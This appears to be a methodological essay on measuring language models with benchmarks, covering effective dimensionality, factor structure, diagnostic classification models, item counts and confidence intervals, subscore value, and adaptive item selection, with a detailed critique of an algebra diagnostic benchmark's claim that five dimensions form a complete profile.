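BFCL has 20 categories of function calling. Three of them test simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, and models' scores on these correlate at up to 0.84. Scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro, two of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, correlate at 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the leaderboard's effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests instruction following, changes it by 0.30.

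High values need more careful interpretation because right-or-wrong answers contain a lot of luck. When one component dominates, the effective dimensionality is close to 1 divided by the square of that component's share of the variance. For BFCL this gives 1 / 0.81², or 1.5. If one ability explained 34% of the variance in a test and luck on single items explained the rest, the effective dimensionality would be about 8, nearly the same as SWE-bench Verified's, even though the test measured only one ability. Sha and Zhao estimate that using binary data roughly doubles the effective dimensionality.

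They suggest two checks. The first is to shuffle each item's answers among the models and count the components that are larger than in the shuffled data. This reduces BigCodeBench's 28.9 dimensions to about eight. The second is to split the models randomly into halves and see whether the same components appear in both. In BigCodeBench, the first component clearly did, the second did marginally, and the rest were unstable, which leaves one or two dimensions.

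The result also depends on whether the researcher analyses single items or averages. In BFCL, the second component explains 26% of the variance in category averages but only 5% in single items. Sha and Zhao conclude that averages can exaggerate the number of dimensions, but in their analysis of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, the result is lower for the averages of its 14 subjects (1.1) than for single items (6.8). Averaging removes chance variation, which lowers the result, but it also gives a small, unusual category as much weight as a large one, which can raise the result. Two results are comparable only if both come from single items or both come from similar averages.

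### PetriBench and the difficulty of its items

For a diagnostic benchmark, the number of dimensions also depends on how hard the items are. PetriBench has the clearest evidence of this. Koussios and colleagues designed it around two dimensions, scope and time horizon, which combine into four categories of question about a system of moving counters:

| | Limited number of moves | Any number of moves |
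|---|---|---|
| One part of the system | How few moves can bring enough counters to a given place? | Can a given move ever happen? Can it always become possible again? |
| The whole system | How many different states can the system reach? | Can the system get stuck? Can the number of counters grow without limit? |

Each of the three difficulty levels has 1,600 questions, 400 per category. The researchers tested 36 configurations of 21 models, where a configuration is a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons. They then calculated how much of the variance in the six tasks' scores belongs to the first component:

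| Level | Share of the first component | Effective dimensionality this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.7% | 1.2 |
| Medium | 87.3% | 1.3 |
| Hard | 78.9% | 1.5–1.6 |

The last column follows from the shares because there are limits on how the other five components can divide the remainder. The share fell by 8.4 percentage points from Medium to Hard (95% interval 6.4 to 12.2), which is a larger decline than chance would explain.

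On easy items, then, a model's profile adds little information beyond its overall score, and profiles can be told apart only when the items are hard enough. This makes sense because a model that solves nearly everything has no visible weaknesses.

Items can also be too hard. Guessing gives 25% on average in PetriBench, and half of the configurations score within four percentage points of that on the hard items. The differences between their profiles probably come mostly from luck or a tendency to favor yes or no. These configurations may account for some of the extra variation at the Hard level, and repeating the analysis without them would show how much.

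The design also changes time horizon and answer format together, because both categories with a limited number of moves require a number as the answer and both categories without a limit require a yes or no. If some models do relatively better on the long-horizon questions, they may be better at reasoning about the long run or only at answering yes/no questions. Asking "Can the system reach at least 40 states in three moves?" would give the short-horizon questions the same format.

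### One factor or several

Other work from 2026 also found one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the first factor's share of the variance at almost 70%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first component accounts for 79% of the variance across twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work.

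Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors there are. Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, kept five, the largest of which accounted for 72% of the shared variance.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
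| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Variance above 1, and 85% of the total explained | 8 |

*Parallel analysis* keeps a component if its variance is larger than that of its counterpart in nearly all random tables of the same size. This threshold falls as the number of models grows. In random tables of Zhu's size, the largest component has a variance of up to about 1.8, whereas with 4,395 models and 19 tests it would be about 1.1. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the studies' sizes. Some also comes from the tests, since a set of 44 can contain more small groups of similar tasks than a set of ten.

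Both rules can also miss a real factor. If the correlations in the invented example were 0.7 within pairs and 0.5 across them, the second component would have a variance of 0.7. A researcher using either rule would discard that component because its variance is smaller than that of a single task. Yet one factor couldn't produce these correlations, since 0.7 × 0.7 does not equal 0.5 × 0.5.

Something like this may have happened in Zhu's data. The second component had a variance of 0.91, against a threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. But when Zhu predicted each work benchmark from the other eleven, using three factors instead of their plain average reduced the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. This suggests that models differ in ways that one number doesn't capture, although the gain was small and reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. Zhu attributes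 the disagreement between the two tests partly to the small sample. A larger sample would lower the threshold, but not below 1, so the second component would still fall short unless its variance also rose.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. One general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark did best overall. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones 95% of the time in held-out data, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. The current evidence is probably best summarized as one large shared factor and smaller ones whose number depends on the tests and the rule used to count them.

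The newest and strongest models may differ from one another in more ways. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. But the lower figure comes from only four models, and it implies an effective dimensionality of 1.9 to 2.1, about what pure noise would give (4 × 4 / (4 + 4) = 2). Krakauer also warns that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. Sha and Zhao have better evidence, from ranking the leaderboard's models by overall score and analysing 500 at a time. The effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

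### Correlations depend on the set of models

All these results describe a set of models as much as a set of tests. This is the main objection to reading them as a count of abilities. Six invented models show how large the effect can be:

| Model | Mathematics | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Small 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Small 3 | 40 | 20 |
| Large 1 | 60 | 80 |
| Large 2 | 70 | 70 |
| Large 3 | 80 | 60 |

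The correlation between scores on the two tests is −1 among the three small models and −1 among the three large ones. Across all six models it is +0.71, because the large models score higher on both tests.

Sha and Zhao found a real case of this kind. Scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, correlate at +0.50 across the leaderboard's 4,576 models. In a subset of 188 models with more detailed published scores, the correlation is −0.64. Someone looking at the full leaderboard might conclude that the two tests partly measure the same thing, while someone looking only at the subset might conclude that being good at one makes a model worse at the other.

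They attribute the reversal largely to model size, but size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When they control for size, the correlation is still +0.32 in the full set and −0.63 in the subset. The well-known models that dominate the subset probably differ from the others in how their developers trained them.

Model size explains part of the general factor, and model age may too. Kearns found that controlling for size lowered the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The sizes of many recent models are secret, so Zhu used release dates instead. Controlling for them lowered the first factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this drop runs from −5 to +33 percentage points, so the drop may be due to chance.

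The number of models in these studies can also be misleading. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified versions of a few base models. A thousand variants of one model provide much less information about how abilities correlate than a thousand separately trained models.

Even a high correlation across a large and varied set of models doesn't show that two tasks use the same process. In a primary school, taller children know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Greater size and more training data can likewise raise a model's scores on both counting and nesting, making the scores correlate. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes a related explanation, that a single ability may describe language models well because they all learned mainly by predicting internet text.

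A low correlation between two tests also does not show that they measure different processes. The correlation can be low because scores on one test depend heavily on chance, because an output limit affects only one test, or because nearly all models get the same score, as on D4 in the algebra benchmark.

BBH and MMLU-Pro scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 in all seven groups of models that Sha and Zhao examined, so anyone ranking similar models can drop one of the two benchmarks. Correlations can also show that one factor isn't enough for a given set of models, but not what the other factors are. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, found that one dimension described the answers poorly but could not identify what the additional dimensions measured.

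A developer has to intervene to find out whether two dimensions depend on the same process, for example by training a model only on nested brackets and checking whether its counting improves too. If it does, the two probably share something, whatever their correlation across models.

### Diagnostic classification models

In the factor analyses above, researchers mostly interpreted the factors only after calculating them. A *diagnostic classification model* reverses this order. The developer first writes a table of the skills each item requires (a *Q-matrix*), and the analysis then estimates which of those skills each test-taker has.

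Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, use a common version called DINA. It assumes a test-taker either has a skill or lacks it, and needs every skill listed for an item to solve it reliably. Each item also has a *slip* rate, the chance that a test-taker with all the listed skills answers wrongly, and a *guess* rate, the chance that a test-taker missing at least one of them answers correctly.

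Suppose there are two skills, multiplying and working through nested brackets, and every item has a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 5%. A model's chance of a correct answer depends on its skills as follows:

| Skills the model has | 7×8 (needs multiplication) | 9−(6−(5−2)) (needs brackets) | 7×(6−(5−2)) (needs both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Multiplication only | 90% | 5% | 5% |
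| Brackets only | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Without the middle column, the rows for "neither" and "brackets only" would be identical, and adding more items of the other two types would not distinguish these models. For a complete classification under DINA, the benchmark therefore needs items that require each skill by itself. The algebra benchmark's items for tree depth contain both additions and multiplications, so it would also need nested items without multiplication.

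The number of possible profiles also grows quickly, because K skills allow 2^K combinations. Liu and colleagues analysed 2,765 models on 903 difficult mathematics problems and sorted the problems into 28 groups, one per skill, which allows about 268 million profiles. Writing a Q-matrix by hand takes experts a long time at this scale, so Liu and colleagues grouped problems with similar texts and solutions, then used the models' answers to correct the matrix. The corrections matter because problems with similar subject matter can require different skills. In BigCodeBench, for example, Sha and Zhao found that knowing whether two tasks used the same software libraries was almost no help in predicting whether the same models would solve them.

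A parametric generator has an advantage here because it sets the structure of every item and can therefore output the Q-matrix along with the problems. But most difficulty dimensions have many levels, while DINA treats each skill as either present or absent. A developer would have to define several skills for one dimension, such as handling brackets up to depth 4 and up to depth 6, and specify that the second includes the first.

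The Q-matrix can also be wrong about how a model solves an item. A developer might list "adding long sums" as a skill needed to add 100 identical terms. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved those items, probably by multiplying, but failed on sums of about 100 different terms. Under DINA, its success on the first kind of item would count as evidence that it can add long sums, and its failure on the second as evidence that it can't. Contradictions like this can reveal a mistake in the Q-matrix, but only if the benchmark tests the same skill in more than one way.

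## How many items a diagnostic profile needs

Every score in a profile is an estimate, and its precision depends mainly on how many items the model answered. That number is unclear for the algebra benchmark. Patil and colleagues write that each level has 50 problems, but they also recommend a profile of 250 problems, 50 for each of five dimensions. The dimensions have 54 levels in total, so 50 problems per level would require 2,700 problems. A 250-problem profile would average fewer than five per level.

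### Checking the reported percentages

The published scores give a clue to the real number. If a model answers 50 items and each answer is either right or wrong, its score must be a multiple of 2%. Three of the reported scores are not:

| Reported score | Right answers out of 50 | Nearest possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 8.5 | 16% or 18% |
| 25% | 12.5 | 24% or 26% |
| 67% | 33.5 | 66% or 68% |

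With six items, one right answer gives 17% and four give 67%. With four items, one right answer gives 25%.

Psychologists use the same check on published averages. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives the example of 28 people who answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their average can't be 5.19, because totals of 145 and 146 give 5.18 and 5.21. Of the 71 psychology articles that Brown and Heathers could test, 36 contained at least one impossible average. They obtained the data behind nine articles and found a reporting error in every one. The check can show that there is a mistake somewhere, but not what the correct number is.

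One explanation that fits the algebra benchmark well is that each dimension had 50 items in total, split as evenly as possible across its levels, with any left over going to the easiest levels.

| Dimension | Levels | Items per level | Reported scores | Matching counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, length | 9 | 6 at the five easiest, 5 at the others | 20% at the far end | 1 of 5 |
| D2, depth | 8 | 7 at the two easiest, 6 at the others | 67% at depths 5 and 7, 17% at depth 8 | 4 of 6, 1 of 6 |
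| D5, branching | 9 | 6 at the five easiest, 5 at the others | 17% at 3 operations, 67% at 5, 20% at 12 | 1 of 6, 4 of 6, 1 of 5 |
| D8, chain length | 12 | 5 at the two easiest, 4 at the others | 50% and 25% at isolated steps | 2 of 4, 1 of 4 |

Every score in the table matches. On D5, the scores of 17% and 67% are at levels that would have six items, and the score of 20% is at a level that would have five. The whole benchmark would then contain 450 items instead of 4,450.

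This is an inference. Sixty items per level would also allow all these percentages, and so would a mixture of totals if Patil and colleagues left out some responses. They could settle the question by publishing the numbers of right answers and total items for each score.

### What four or six items can show

A 95% interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with a score. "True accuracy" here means the share a model would get right if it answered every item the generator could write at that level. For a score p from n items, the *Wilson interval* is

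(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Right answers | Score | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 5–70% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 51–100% |
| 1 of 6 | 17% | 3–56% |
| 4 of 6 | 67% | 30–90% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 61–100% |
| 33 of 50 | 66% | 52–78% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |

Many evaluations of language models use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which assumes a large number of items. For 4 of 6 it gives 29% to 104%, and for 6 of 6 it gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that six items leave no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated models with known true accuracy. Even with 100 items, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals that start by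 assuming all accuracies are equally likely. For 4 of 6, the Bayesian interval is 29% to 90%, almost the same as Wilson's.

Bowyer and colleagues also argue that an evaluator should treat the sub-tasks of a large benchmark separately. The same reasoning applies to difficulty levels. If a benchmark has six items at depth 7, its score at that depth is only as precise as six items allow, however many items it has in total.

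Some of the algebra results hold up even if the small item counts are right. At three operations per branch, the seven models would have made five errors in total, all by Llama 3 8B. Randomly distributed errors would all fall on a single model about once in 20,000 tries. The double dissociation between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3 235B also holds up. On nested brackets, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have 4, 0 and 0 right out of six at depths 5, 7 and 8, against 6, 4 and 1 for Qwen3 235B. Two equally good models would show a gap this large in that direction about 3 times in 1,000. On repeated addition, Claude 3.5 Haiku made no errors, while Qwen3 235B's accuracy dropped sharply.

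Other results become much weaker. The difference between 67% and 100% at depth 5 is two items out of six, which chance could easily produce. On D8, GPT-4o Mini went from 100% at four steps to 0% at five, and Patil and colleagues suggest "a hard internal switch". A steep fall without a switch could also produce these scores. A model with a true accuracy of 80% at four steps and 20% at five would get four out of four and then none out of four about one time in six.

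The evidence for the collapse on D4 is stronger when we combine levels. Each level would have only three or four products-to-add items, so 0% at 30 products alone is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 49%. But each model would have failed about 26 items in a row from 30 to 200 products, which limits its average accuracy over that range to about 13%. We can therefore be fairly confident that the models fail on very long sums, but much less sure exactly where the failures begin.

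### How far a failure point can move

The failure point a developer reads off a curve may change with a fresh set of items. Suppose a model's true accuracy on chains is 88% at four steps, 73% at five, 50% at six, 27% at seven and 12% at eight. The developer tests it on chains of 1 to 12 steps and records the first length at which it gets fewer than half the items right.

| Recorded failure point | With 4 items per level | With 50 items per level |
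|---|---|---|
| 4 steps or fewer | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5 steps | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 steps | 29% | 44% |
| 7 steps | 45% | 56% |
| 8 steps | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| 9 steps or more | 1% | Under 0.1% |

With four items per level, the same model's measured failure point could plausibly fall anywhere from five to eight steps. If two models with this curve were each tested on their own random items, their measured failure points would be at least two steps apart about one time in five. With 50 items per level, the measured failure point is almost always six or seven steps.

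### Why a profile needs more data than a total score

A total score needs to be precise only as a whole. A profile has to show, for example, that a model is worse at nesting than at counting, and the difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If a model gets about half of all items right, a set of 250 items gives these margins:

| Quantity | Items | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 250 | ±6 points |
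| Score on one dimension | 50 | ±14 points |
| Difference between two dimensions | 50 on each | ±20 points |

To measure the difference as precisely as the total, the developer would need 500 items per dimension, or 2,500 for five dimensions.

These margins describe a single model. To find out whether a test can distinguish several test-takers, psychometricians calculate its *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between them. A reliability of 0.85 means that 85% of the variation is real and 15% is chance. For the difference between two scores that vary equally, the formula, which appears in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, is

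r_difference = ((r_xx + r_yy)/2 − r_xy) / (1 − r_xy)

Here r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two scores and r_xy is the correlation between them. If both reliabilities are 0.85 and the correlation is 0.75, the result is

(0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.40

Even when two scores are fairly reliable, 60% of the variance in their difference can be error. If each score has a variance of 1, of which 0.15 is error, the difference has an error variance of 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. If the scores also correlate at 0.75, the total variance of the difference is only 2 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.50, because most of what they have in common cancels out. *The reliability paradox* describes the same effect in psychological experiments, where researchers often subtract a baseline score because it correlates with the score of interest.

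The real part of the difference has a variance of 0.20, so a reliability of 0.80 would require reducing the error variance from 0.30 to 0.05. That takes six times as many items on each dimension.

If the two scores correlated at 0.40 instead of 0.75, the same calculation would give their difference a higher reliability, 0.75. But scores on different tests usually correlate strongly across language models, because one large factor explains most of the variation, so a developer should expect differences to be less reliable than this. Reliability can also be low when the measurement is good. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that the reliability of a difference approaches zero when all the test-takers have nearly the same true difference, even if the test measures it precisely. A developer should therefore publish the error margins as well.

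### When a subscore adds something to the total

Educational testers have long been asked for diagnostic reports, and many tests report *subscores*, scores on one part of the test, such as the mathematics questions in an exam for teachers. Haberman (2005) proposed guidelines for deciding which subscores are worth reporting in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011) explain in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* that a subscore adds value only if it predicts a person's true ability in that part better than the total score does.

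A test's total score can predict mathematics ability better than its mathematics score. The total includes more questions, so it has less random error. If people who are good at mathematics are usually good at everything else on the test, this gain in precision can outweigh the harm from including questions on other subjects.

Their main example is a test for primary-school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. The table shows how well each score predicts true ability in the subject, on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming everyone is average and 1 is a perfect prediction.

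| Subject | Prediction from the subscore | Prediction from the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics subscore adds anything, which is a common result. In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, Sinharay (2010) applied the criterion to 25 tests and found that 16 had no useful subscores. The other nine had at least 24 questions per subscore on average, and only some of their subscores were useful. In simulations, a useful subscore needed roughly 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 after correcting for random error.

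Sinharay and colleagues also showed what happens with fewer questions. They divided the mathematics and science questions into three similar short tests, each with ten questions per subject. On one short test, 384 people scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, which looks like a clear profile. On each of the other two, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science. Another 373 people had the opposite profile, with 7 in science and 5 in mathematics, and only about half of them did better in science the next time. (Science was the harder subject on average, which partly explains why the second group did worse.)

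A developer can estimate in advance whether a subscore will be useful. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, derived this approximation from simulations:

value added = 1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂

The subscore's reliability is r₁, and r₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for random error. A result above 1 means that the subscore is worth reporting. In the earlier example with two dimensions, r₁ is 0.85 and r₂ is 0.75/0.85, or 0.88, so the result is 0.99. Haberman's exact method gives the same answer, since the total predicts true ability on either dimension slightly better (0.86) than that dimension's own score does (0.85). Neither dimension's score adds anything to the total, even though each looks reliable.

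Both methods need enough test-takers to estimate reliabilities and correlations, and seven models are far too few. Even with more models, a value near 1 might be due to chance. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) describes statistical tests for this.

When a subscore is too imprecise, a tester can combine it with the total. Sinharay and colleagues imagine someone who scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics on the teachers' test and close to average overall. The best estimate of this person's true mathematics score is 13.1 from the subscore alone, 18.3 from the total alone and 14.4 from both. The combined estimates were more accurate in all four subjects. But they pull an unusual weakness towards the model's general level, which is a drawback in a diagnostic benchmark because the developer is looking for such weaknesses.

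### One seed, one prompt and one run

The intervals so far account only for random variation in which items the generator produced. Patil and colleagues used one random seed (42), one prompt, and a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the word with the highest probability.

Giving every model the same items makes comparisons between models fairer, since a hard item affects them all. But if the four items at one level happen to be unusually hard, all seven curves dip together, and the dip looks like a limit common to all the models. Testing the models on a second set of items, generated with a new seed, would be an easy check.

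At temperature zero a model usually gives the same answer every time, which makes results easier to repeat. But a model that favors the right answer only slightly then looks the same as one that gives it nearly all the probability. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead collected 20 responses from each model to each item to see how consistent the answers were.

Repeated responses are a poor substitute for new items when the goal is to measure accuracy at a level. If a developer tests n items and collects T responses to each, the variance of the score is

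B/n + W/(nT)

B is the variance of the model's success rate from item to item, and W is the average variance of repeated responses to the same item. More responses shrink only the second term. With an average accuracy of 50%, B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, the same 120 responses give very different precision:

| Design | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|
| 6 items, 20 responses each | 16 points |
| 30 items, 4 responses each | 8 points |
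| 120 items, 1 response each | 5 points |

The last design is usually best because a generator can produce new items with little extra work. Repeated responses are more useful for finding faulty items or studying how a model behaves on a particular problem.

Adding items helps only if they differ from those already in the set. Each level of D7, the counting dimension, may have only nine possible items, so a set of 50 would include most of them five or six times. At temperature zero, the repeats would add almost no information. The nine items would, however, cover everything the generator can produce at that level, and a developer would have to change the generator to test other numbers.

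The wording of the prompt affects all the items, so adding items can't reduce the uncertainty it causes. If a model's accuracy varied across reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, a score from one prompt would have a margin of about ±10 points even with a million items. A developer can estimate this effect by dividing the items among several prompts.

### Getting more from the same number of items

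When a benchmark uses a fixed set of levels, most of its items can be too easy or too hard to help locate the point where models fail. On the algebra benchmark's D4 items, all seven models scored 100% at the four easiest of the 14 levels and 0% at the eight hardest, so only the levels with 20 and 25 products could help locate that point. Those two levels would have about eight items out of a total of 50.

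A benchmark can also miss an improvement that affects only difficulties between two neighbouring items, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. Repeating the test doesn't help. On D4, a developer could raise a model's limit from 13 products to 19 without changing any of its scores, if the model's accuracy falls steeply enough. Sun, Yu and colleagues also found that large gaps in difficulty between items were common in 25 popular benchmarks. They reduced the combined size of each benchmark's three largest gaps by 21–39% by adding just three rewritten items in the right places.

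With a generator, a developer can choose the levels separately for each model. A budget of 50 items for D4 might work like this:

1. Use 14 items to find the rough range, two each at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 products.
2. If the model succeeds at 16 and fails at 32, use 30 items between those levels. After a right answer, make the next item slightly longer, and after a wrong answer make it slightly shorter. The items will then cluster around the length at which the model is right half the time.
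3. Spend the last six items on levels far from that point.

Step 3 protects against irregular curves. On D7, GPT-4o Mini failed at 60 terms but scored 100% at 100 terms. A search that stopped at the first failures would have missed this.

Adaptive tests of this kind are harder to build from existing benchmarks, because their developers first have to estimate each item's difficulty. Hu and colleagues mention several attempts to reduce the number of items an evaluation needs by modeling item difficulty, including *tinyBenchmarks* and *metabench*. A generator's levels provide a rough order of difficulty from the start.

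The developer can also fit one curve to all the answers instead of treating each level separately. A simple choice for chains is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(m − x)))

Here x is the number of steps, m is the threshold at which the model gets half of the items right, and a is the slope. The invented model in the resampling example has m = 6 and a = 1. An item at which the model's chance of success is p contributes a²p(1 − p) to the information about the threshold, which is greatest when p is 50%. The standard error of the threshold is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With n items, it can't be smaller than

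2 / (a√n)

For the invented model, 48 items give roughly these results, if the developer already knows the slope:

| Use of the 48 items | Standard error of the failure point or threshold |
|---|---|
| 4 items at each of 12 levels, taking the first level below 50% | 0.9 steps |
| The same answers, with a fitted curve | 0.5 steps |
| All items near the threshold, with a fitted curve | 0.3 steps |

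Fitting a curve to the same answers improves precision as much as tripling the number of items, and moving the items close to the threshold improves it as much as tripling the number again. In practice the developer also has to estimate the slope, so some items should be at levels where the model gets about 20% or 80% right.

Kaiser and colleagues used this approach for CogniLoad, but they gave every model the same grid of levels, and much of it was too easy for the strongest models. GPT-5 made only 105 errors on its 1,400 puzzles, so those puzzles contain at most as much information about its thresholds as 420 puzzles at the right difficulty would. Since its length threshold of 383 statements lies outside the tested range, it would have been better to replace some of the 20-statement puzzles, which GPT-5 almost always solved, with 400-statement puzzles.

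### How many items it takes to tell two thresholds apart

Developers often want to know whether one model's threshold is really higher than another's. Suppose each model gets n items near its own threshold and both curves have the slope a. The difference between the estimated thresholds then has a standard error of √2 × 2/(a√n). By the usual standard, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and only a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. This requires the true difference δ to be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

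n = 63 / (aδ)²

With a slope of 1, the numbers for each model on one dimension are:

| True difference between the thresholds | Items near the thresholds | Items spread evenly over 12 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 16 | 48 |
| 1 step | 63 | 190 |
| Half a step | 252 | 758 |

The number of items needed also depends on how steeply accuracy falls. If the items are near the thresholds, halving the slope quadruples the number needed, and doubling the slope cuts it to a quarter. If the items are evenly spread, the number only roughly doubles or halves, because a steeper curve also leaves fewer levels at which the model's success is uncertain. The smallest numbers are approximate, because the formula assumes a fairly large sample.

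Fifty items spread evenly along each dimension are enough to detect a difference of about two steps. They can separate Llama 3 8B from a model that handles much longer chains, but they can't rank models whose failure points are one step apart.

The developer may need fewer items if both models answer the same ones. Bowyer and colleagues recommend analysing these answers in pairs, because this reduces the influence of items that are unusually hard for both models. Pairing works best when the two thresholds are close, because the same items are then informative about both.

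Comparing many models requires more items. Seven models form 21 pairs, and comparing each pair on five dimensions makes 105 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, about five of these comparisons would show a difference at the 5% level by chance. A strict correction for this raises the number of items needed from the 63 in the table to about 150.

A claim about the shape of a profile needs more data too. To show that one model's lead over another is larger on chains than on nested brackets, the developer has to estimate four thresholds instead of two, which doubles the variance and therefore the number of items needed. With a slope of 1 on both dimensions, detecting a lead that is one level larger takes 126 items per model and dimension if the items are near the thresholds, or 379 if they are spread evenly. Five dimensions would take 630 or 1,895 items per model. With only 250 items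 per model across the five dimensions, a developer could reliably detect a difference between leads of at least 1.6 levels if the items are near the thresholds, or 2.8 levels if they are spread evenly.

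## Whether a short list of dimensions can be a complete profile

More items would make the five curves in the short algebra test more precise, but they wouldn't show whether five curves are enough. Patil and colleagues say they are, and their argument has this form:

1. The nine dimensions cover every failure in algebra that earlier studies of language models have documented.
2. Four of the nine (D1, D3, D6 and D9) add nothing to the rest, so a test can leave them out.
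3. The other five are independent of each other.
4. A model's results on those five therefore describe its algebraic reasoning completely.

The comparisons between models gave little support for the claim that the five dimensions are independent. Even if they were, that wouldn't make the profile complete, because dimensions can be independent of each other while others that matter are missing from the list. Parking and reading road signs may be independent skills, but a driving test that checked only those two could pass people who can't overtake safely.

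### Failures outside the five dimensions

A list of documented failures contains only what researchers have looked for. Patil and colleagues draw partly on a 2026 survey by Song and co-workers, who sorted more than 200 papers on reasoning failures into types. Such a survey is a good source of dimensions, but it can't show that none are missing. Most models scored near zero on factoring quadratics in the algebra benchmark, a failure that none of its nine dimensions predicted.

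The nine dimensions don't cover every documented failure either. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted models' scores considerably. The algebra benchmark presents bare formulas under a single prompt, so it can't detect this weakness.

The short test is narrower still. In the published examples, the items for its five dimensions use only numbers. Unknowns, like the x in 3x+6=−9, appear only in D6, which the short test omits. A developer could therefore complete the "algebraic" profile without testing whether the model can solve an equation.

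The five-part profile also leaves out a failure that Patil and colleagues use to motivate the benchmark. They cite a study by Dziri and co-workers in which GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones. None of the five remaining dimensions involves multiplying two long numbers, although D8 chains can multiply a long running result by a small number. Two models could therefore have identical profiles even if one multiplied eight-digit numbers correctly and the other failed at four digits.

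### When a dimension is redundant

A dimension is *redundant* if a model's results on it can be predicted from its results on the others. A flat or irregular curve can have causes other than redundancy. The levels may be too easy to produce failures, the tested models may all happen to fail at the same level when other models wouldn't, or the setting may not measure what its name suggests. In these cases the developer should change the levels, the models or the generator, because dropping the dimension could hide a real weakness.

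| Dropped dimension | Reason given | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| D1, length | Long expressions are deeply nested or contain long chains | Not redundant, since models solve sums far longer than their D2 and D8 scores would suggest |
| D3, operator | Nearly all scores are close to 100% | Untested, since the items contain no operators hard enough to cause failures |
| D6, solution ambiguity | The pattern reflects familiarity with operators | Unclear, since the setting changes the whole kind of problem |
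| D9, size of numbers | Large numbers cause trouble only in multiplication | Not redundant, since no remaining dimension contains long multiplications |

The case of D3 directly contradicts the conclusion. Patil and colleagues would add an extended D3, with harder operators, to any full diagnosis. This would be a sixth dimension, and they haven't yet tested its hard levels.

They drop length because expressions of more than 200 tokens almost always contain deep nesting or long chains. This may be true of expressions in general, but the D1 items are plain sums. Their generator builds a sum such as 2+3+4+9 as 2+(3+(4+9)), so a sum of 101 numbers could be said to have a depth of 100. Qwen3 235B solved more than 40% of sums that long, but only 17% of the D2 items at depth 8. The same sum could also be described as a chain of 100 steps, if the solver adds from left to right, but no model solved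 a D8 chain of 12 steps. On either description, D2 and D8 scores predict D1 scores poorly.

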